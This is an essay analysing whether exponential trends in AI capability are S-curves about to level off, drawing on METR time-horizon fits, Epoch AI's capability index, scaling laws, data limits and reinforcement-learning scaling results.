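# Are today's exponential AI trends S-curves about to saturate?

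## What an S-curve is and why it is hard to recognise early

An S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, is a pattern of growth that looks exponential at first, is fastest in absolute terms at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling. Epidemics, animal populations in a limited habitat and the spread of new products often follow one. A quantity that grows exponentially has no midpoint or ceiling and keeps doubling in the same length of time, called its doubling time.

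Several measures of artificial intelligence have improved steadily for years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In hours, the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single figure for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Developers also record a language model's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The loss measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

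Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect progress to flatten soon, and a common argument for that view is that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis put the argument strongly in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), writing that any exponential that describes a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. Hardly anyone disputes this. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that physical or practical limits eventually stop every process. But Modis's statement is equally true whether the limit is one doubling away or thirty, and anyone planning around AI needs to know whether growth will stop soon, before models reach some level that matters. The position paper *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues that it will, on the grounds that METR's data have already passed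 their inflection point, where absolute growth stops rising and begins to fall. Supporting that claim requires evidence about where the ceiling is.

### The arithmetic of levelling off

In a logistic curve, the quantity y at time t is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the ceiling, t0 the time of the midpoint and r the initial growth rate. The relative growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), the initial rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unused. While y is small this factor is almost 1, so the curve is almost exponential. Absolute growth is the relative rate times y itself, and it peaks when y is half of K, which is why the inflection point lies there.

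The table shows how a quantity that at first doubles every four months (r is about 0.173 per month) approaches its ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, relative to the initial rate | Doubling time at that moment | Time left to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 4.0 months | 39.9 months |
| 1% | 99% | 4.0 months | 26.5 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months | 12.7 months |
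| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, about a year before the midpoint, the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks, which modest measurement errors would hide. Even at the midpoint, a pure exponential extrapolated from 1% of the ceiling would be too high by only a factor of two.

The table also supports the sceptics in one respect, because even a tenfold error about the ceiling delays the midpoint by only about 13 months. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than they think, a quantity they placed at 1% of its ceiling is at 0.1%, and the midpoint is 39.9 months away instead of 26.5. But the extra growth takes the quantity ten times higher than they expected, which matters more than the delay if the worry is what AI can do at its peak.

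### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty to the damping term, the factor 1 − y/K that slows growth as the quantity y approaches its ceiling K. Early data contain much information about the growth rate but very little about the damping. Real processes also need not follow the logistic formula. They construct a family of curves whose damping has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point each curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken there could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

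Fits to early data also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a disease outbreak and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the real inflection point arrived, each new fit put it close to the date of the forecast. In a simpler test, John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the fitting routine found no solution when the data stopped at the midpoint. When the data ran somewhat past the midpoint, it found one, but estimates of the parameter Cook wanted ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

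Forecasters have made this mistake with real data. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. As Sandberg and colleagues recount, papers have since regularly predicted an imminent world peak while output kept rising, even though oil is finite and the data are good. A July 2020 paper projected a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but about a year later the actual count was at least ten times that.

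### Stacked S-curves

A field can grow exponentially even if every method in it saturates, as long as new methods keep arriving, each with a higher ceiling. Suppose a new method arrives each year and takes about a year to approach its ceiling. If the first tops out at 1 unit, the second at 10, the third at 100 and the fourth at 1,000, the total at the end of each year will be about 1, 11, 111 and 1,111. The total grows about tenfold a year, although every method except the newest has stopped growing.

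This result depends on new methods arriving at regular intervals and on each ceiling being the same multiple of the last. If the fourth method comes a year late, the total stays near 111 for a year, then resumes its earlier growth at a tenth of the level it would otherwise have reached. If each ceiling is only three times the last, the total ends up tripling each year. If the ratio between ceilings keeps shrinking towards 1, exponential growth ends even if the methods arrive on time.

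*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes technological progress as a series of S-curves, with each new technology taking over from the last. It plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, built with five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology reached its limits, yet the doubling time of the whole series shortened from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was an S-curve and would end by 2019, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones. He argued that successors would arrive on time because each generation of tools helps to build the next, as when engineers use computers to design chips.

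Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that such cascades form a larger S-curve, an envelope, which also saturates. In his model, the component curves grow longer and larger until the middle of the envelope, then shorter and smaller, so a technology whose generations have shortened to 30% of the longest one's duration is about 87% exhausted. Modis also proposed a way to estimate the ceiling before growth slows. He argued that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about 10% of its eventual growth, so anything that already does is within a factor of about 14 of its limit. At a four-month doubling time, growing by a factor of 14 takes about 15 months if growth doesn't slow.

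That rule would be useful if it held, but it rests only on an analogy with tree seedlings and three historical cases. In one of the three, Moore's law, Modis had constrained the fitted curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He also forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years and grow again only later, but well over half of humanity was online by the early 2020s. Kurzweil's forecast was too high. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, when a graphics card at about that price delivered roughly 5 × 10^13 in ordinary precision. Growth had continued, but it had not accelerated as he assumed.

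The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis matters for AI because when new methods follow one another faster and faster, Kurzweil sees acceleration, while Modis sees a technology near exhaustion. The size of the steps could show which of them is right, since in Modis's envelope the late steps get smaller as the intervals between them get shorter.

### Trends that flattened and trends that did not

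Airspeed records rose through a series of S-curves and then stopped. According to Alexander, three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each improved up to a limit and were replaced by a better one, until the last reached about 3,500 km/h. The record stayed there because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

The opposite happened with solar power. The *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, repeatedly projected that new installations would level off at about their current pace, but they kept growing. Alexander adds the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in several countries would stop falling, but the decline continued. In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend had to bend eventually, but they had no good grounds for predicting when.

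There were grounds for predicting a plateau in airspeed, because an engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for what came next. Where nobody understands the process that well, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a trend an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of an end within two. But the result depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Several measures show progress speeding up in 2024, and a trend only two years old has a 50% chance of ending within two years under the same rule. Lindy's law is a fair reply to someone who expects a plateau simply because plateaus happen, but it is weak evidence about AI.

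### The shape depends on the scale

All of this assumes that the vertical axis measures the right thing. On many AI charts it shows a percentage, which cannot exceed 100 however much the models improve.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished problems that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as research-level mathematics. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model of that name, which scored 97.6%. The early and late scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Those changes may explain some of the rise, but hardly most of it.

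A score of 97.6% on the 41 remaining problems means the model solved 40 of them. The curve must now flatten because only one problem is left to solve. This is benchmark saturation, which is different from capability saturation, where models stop getting better at mathematics. A score near 100% is no evidence of capability saturation. The same model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

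The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) makes the opposite inference. It criticises charts in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponentials to benchmark percentages. One of those curves was due to pass 100% within weeks, and the essay is right that an S-curve suits such data better. But it then concludes that AI itself is improving more slowly, which wrongly treats the test's maximum score as a limit on the models.

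Epoch AI's index shows why the inference fails. The ECI rests on the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If C rises by the same amount every month, the score on each benchmark traces an exact S-curve over time. METR's model has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in the place of capability. If that logarithm rises in a straight line, the horizon in hours rises exponentially. One steady improvement can therefore be S-shaped on a benchmark, straight on the ECI and exponential in hours.

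Lewis (2026) concludes in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. Measuring capability in hours gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to hours, that single update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons partly reflects how people work, since the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. The ECI's straight line is no more fundamental, because its units depend on the choice of σ, and a clipped linear function fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic one. Pretraining loss is a precise number, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, since a person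 who reacts twice as fast is not necessarily twice as clever.

Individual releases raise the same difficulty. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, the score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while the score on LifeSciBench rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, even though the predecessor was about 40 points short of the maximum. The size of the improvement depends on the test, which makes it hard to check whether new methods are adding less than old ones, as Modis's envelope requires.

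Lewis's argument counts against both sides. A change of scale can straighten a chart that curves upwards or one that flattens, so neither shape establishes whether capability is growing exponentially or levelling off. But if new models stopped outperforming old ones on tests where higher scores were still possible, every scale that ranks the models in the same order would show the halt. Short of that, anyone making a claim about saturation has to say which quantity they mean, such as hours of work, prediction error or money, which Lewis finds the least bad measure.

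## Warnings of a wall and the turn to reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

Gary Marcus's best-known warning was his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Deep learning trains large neural networks on large collections of examples, and the popular plan for improving it was scaling, which means making both larger. Marcus accepted that scaling made models better at predicting text. But he cited research from DeepMind and Google suggesting that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

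Marcus's remedy was a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules like those in ordinary software. He noted that a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by about three to one in a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack. In the essay, he did not say when progress in deep learning would halt or at what level, and he did not predict that AI as a whole would stop improving. He wrote that the growing interest in hybrids made him optimistic for the first time in 40 years.

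Reasoning, at least, kept improving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that the best models solved about 5% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark when it appeared in 2021, about 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. Google's Minerva reached the 50% mark without a calculator or other symbolic tool. Marcus conceded early in 2025 that his essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

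Marcus nevertheless considers the essay vindicated. In a May 2026 post, he wrote that it had argued that scaling pure language models would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. He said it had never been about AI's upper limits. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to leaked source code with a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, and concludes that such rules, not scaling, made the product better. The code alone is not enough to show this. One would have to run the same rules around an older, weaker model, and Marcus reports no such comparison.

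In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published on 22 November 2026, Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He credited months of guidance from Alpöge, a mathematician, and the proof checker Lean with its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubted that the approach would carry over to fields where nobody can check answers as strictly. His other complaints that month, there and in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, were that AI is unreliable and unprofitable. Those may be good reasons not to invest in an AI company, but they are not evidence that capabilities are levelling off.

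### Why each gain costs more than the last

The scaling laws that Marcus distrusted had diminishing returns built into them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that pretraining loss follows a power law. When neither data nor model size holds training back, their formula for the loss L at training compute C is roughly

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

where C0 is a constant. Cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times the compute. A second cut of 10% takes another eightfold increase, or 68 times the original amount, and a third brings the total to more than 550 times.

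A power law has no inflection point. Returns diminish from the start but never run out. Later versions of the law add a floor to the loss, because no model could predict all of a text. If developers multiply compute by ten each year, the loss falls by about 11% a year. Steady progress therefore depends on exponential growth in training inputs, and it slows when developers can no longer pay for that growth or run out of text.

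### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner turned this dependence into a forecasting method by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in the inputs to training. He estimated that the computing power used for the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute the same performance requires as methods improve, was growing at about the same rate. Together, they raise "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

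| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | The four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude means a 100,000-fold increase. This is somewhat higher than the underlying trends imply, since one order of magnitude a year for four years gives only four. Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". It covers techniques that draw out abilities a model already has, such as letting it work step by step or use tools. He concluded that the years to 2027 would bring another jump as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

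Aschenbrenner's count of inputs is more solid than his inference from inputs to abilities. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then assumed that the same number of further tenfold increases in inputs would produce an equally large gain in ability. The scaling laws don't guarantee this, because they predict loss rather than ability. He also identified the most likely way for the forecast to fail, writing that without new methods, developers would run out of internet text and progress would plateau despite the investment.

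### The data wall

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026, as Fortune later reported. In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues forecast a later date, partly because researchers had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could perform as well as those trained on curated collections of books and articles.

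Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of text for training language models at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Tokens are the fragments of words that models process, each about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate starts from the web pages that Google indexes, which hold about 510 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. It then allowed for repetition, since training on the same text several times can be as useful as training once on up to about five times as much fresh text.

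The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in just under four years, matching the forecast's median of 2028. The forecast's full range ran from 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheaper to run. Large errors in the stock estimate move the date only modestly, as do large errors in the ceiling of an S-curve. If the true stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, the date slips by about 16 months.

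The forecast described when demand would meet supply, and Villalobos and colleagues expected that synthetic data and more efficient learning might allow progress to continue past that point. Later experiments suggest that such substitutes help but have limits. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Repetition lowered the loss on unseen text at first, but it rose again once the models overfitted, or learned their training text too closely.

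Rewriting existing documents with a language model extends the supply of training text further than repeating them does. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier study of more than a thousand small models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text. The fitted curves projected that these mixtures would reach a lower minimum loss than natural text alone, although training on rewritten text alone did worse than training on natural text. The paper also describes a study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for human text. These experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs, so they are weak evidence of when a leading laboratory would reach such a limit.

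### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing AI companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest planned model was late. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to popularise scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

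Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X that "there is no wall". In December Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data", since there is only one internet, and that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that there were now three scaling laws, covering pretraining, the training that follows it, and the time a model spends thinking about an answer. Altman and Huang had a commercial interest in continued spending, but their claims about all the methods combined are compatible with Sutskever's claim about pretraining alone.

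The power law also roughly predicted a smaller jump. GPT-4 used 30 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. A successor with ten times GPT-4's compute should have gained only half to two-thirds as much from it as GPT-4 did, even with unlimited text. The reports were still right about pretraining, since OpenAI's own record, published in November 2026, shows little improvement in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Epoch AI had thought that 2026 was the first year in which text might run out.

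### How reasoning models opened a second curve

Before these reports, in September 2024, OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which improved in another way. A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. It attempts the same problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model learns to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so it can benefit from much more inference-time compute, the computation it uses while answering.

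OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and that o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for RL and of the compute used for each answer, so each equal gain again required multiplying the compute. But both amounts started low, so increasing them tenfold cost little.

Aschenbrenner had described this opportunity three months before o1. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens, four orders of magnitude more, would correspond to months of work. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play had improved performance about as much as one order of magnitude more in training. He reasoned that if language models behaved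 similarly, four orders of magnitude more compute at inference might help about as much as three more in pretraining, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, the successor to o1, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Ben Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. Anyone who tracked only pretraining would have seen a plateau and missed this 22-point improvement. For scale, Epoch AI set the index so that 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) from GPT-5 (August 2025).

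Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining supplies. If so, gains from RL should eventually stop unless the underlying model improves too. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) partly tests this on open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the ECI rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So RL and related methods kept adding to capability after their first jump, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

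The turn to reasoning models supports part of what Marcus wrote in 2022. More text and larger networks were not enough, and RL often relies on symbolic programs to check answers. But developers were still improving a neural network, and they did so by using much more compute to train it.

### Does the second curve have a ceiling?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured how RL gains level off in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted the share of problems a model solves, its pass rate R, to the compute C spent on RL:

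R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is exactly logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In one set of runs B was about 2. At that value, doubling compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% to 80% of its eventual gain, a second doubling takes it to 94%, and ten times the midpoint compute takes it to 99%.

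The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 of these held back for testing. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. A forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was also accurate. These results are good evidence for the shape of the curve, although neither forecast extended beyond three times the compute used to fit it.

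The team's best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 on the smaller model, well below the test's maximum score of 1.0, so the test itself was not the limit. The ceiling comes partly from how RL works. A problem that the model always solves or always fails contributes nothing to training, because no attempt does better than the others. As training goes on, fewer problems in a fixed set remain useful.

However, the ceiling depended on the training recipe. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a different training objective also raised it. A bigger model had a higher ceiling too, and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model approach the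 same ceiling sooner. Some recipes that looked better at small scale had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that judged them too early would have picked the wrong one.

The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, but companies keep changing both. Khatri and colleagues therefore found an S-curve for each recipe but did not establish a ceiling for RL in general. This is consistent with a longer trend made up of successive S-curves, in which case progress depends on how quickly developers find recipes with higher ceilings.

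Another argument for a slowdown is that the total training budget may soon limit RL compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its model R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. From that level, RL compute can grow about 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and about one and a half such increases would close that gap. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that RL might reach the limits of the total training budget within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the budget, roughly fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

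The arithmetic is sound, and it implies a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 if compute was the main reason for RL's rapid gains. Better training recipes weaken that conclusion because they get more from the same number of GPU-hours. Epoch AI later found that capabilities had been rising faster since 2024, but this fits both explanations, since a temporary boost from scaling RL while it still used little compute would at first look the same as a lasting one.

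### Why AGI is a different question

Much of the scepticism of these years was about whether language models could ever become AGI. That is a separate question from whether the trends are about to flatten, because a trend can continue for years without reaching AGI or flatten only after passing it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2023 that large language models were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks that systems trained to predict text lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires, and that researchers should instead build systems that learn a model of that world. He could be right even if language models keep improving at software and mathematics for another decade.

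The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result shows that the laboratories' optimism was a minority view in the wider field, but it does not predict when any measure of progress would level off.

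François Chollet, another prominent sceptic, partly changed his mind. He designed the ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, to test the ability to adapt to new problems, which he thought language models lacked. In December 2024 a version of o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step forward and wrote that people would need to update their intuitions about AI. But he did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

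## Which curve fits the data, 2025 to 2026

METR's time horizon has become the main test case for claims that AI progress is levelling off, because it has no maximum score. Researchers have fitted exponentials, S-curves and faster-than-exponential curves to much the same data. Several of these curves fit the past data about equally well, so the results of AI models released after the fits are a better test of the curves.

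### How METR measures the trend

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, take a skilled person seconds, and the longest take more than a day of work. They timed people with relevant experience on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, t. They then ran each model on each task about eight times.

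METR first fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which gives the model a 33% chance on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

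METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. The first step does not use release dates, so the method does not force the points to fall on a straight line.

The doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few to establish a new trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured many of the models.

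| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks made the trend steeper. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Comparing doubling times across the two suites can therefore suggest an acceleration that comes from the change in tasks. But on both suites, the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period from 2019.

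### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most direct challenge to METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, released in February 2026 and later a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. It typically missed the horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

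That comparison depends mostly on the newest models, because the errors are in minutes rather than logarithms. Overestimating GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by 100% adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300. An S-curve can therefore score well by passing close to the last few models, even if it misses the early ones by large factors. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm, where a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising the same error they used to compare the two, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the line has two.

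They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ1 × B × (1 + γ2 × R)

B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. B and R both follow S-curves over time, and R is zero for models without reasoning. The fit put the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, exponential growth continued after 2024 because reasoning arrived as base models were flattening. This stack of two S-curves resembles what happened when pretraining gains slowed and o1 appeared.

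The plateau, however, is an assumption of the model. B and R each have a ceiling, so h must have one too, whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of several S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its midpoint and then levels off. A third method would postpone the plateau, and data on the first two cannot show whether a third is coming. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

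The error scores do little to support the S-shape either. When Ge and colleagues replaced both S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials, the error was 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's plain exponential. This version becomes a plain exponential when its reasoning term is zero, so it could have the larger error only because the researchers fitted the two models by different criteria.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors across these criteria is unfair. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and they say that multiplying base quality by reasoning is an assumption that still needs validation. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer their curve as a competing hypothesis, not a rigorous forecast. They misreport METR's paper on one point, saying that it placed the inflection point far in the future. In the appendix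 to the paper's first version, METR says that predicting when or whether the horizon will plateau is essentially impossible.

### What later models showed

The leading models released around June 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The single S-curve has its inflection point there, at half its ceiling, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. About seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published an estimate above that ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. The estimate was weak evidence against the curve because its 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

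The result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, was stronger evidence. After correcting a modelling mistake in early March, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Even the lower bound is well above 200 minutes. The new task suite can't explain the difference, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%.

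The two-part model allowed more growth and stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. But Opus 4.6 was above that exponential too. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have given only a little over three hours by February 2026.

By May the suite had few hard tasks left, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

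*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November finding counts against a plateau in the abilities concerned, but it does not rule out this slowdown, because growth can slow and still be exponential.

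Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that abilities are uneven, but scores from a single date can't show whether progress has levelled off. In the original study, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, on both messy and tidy tasks. None of those tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper.

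Evidence from inside the companies is less favourable to METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. Estimates on METR's scale, derived from the models' ECI scores, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, it would be evidence that the benchmark trend does not carry over to real work.

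### Why the slope is firmer than the level

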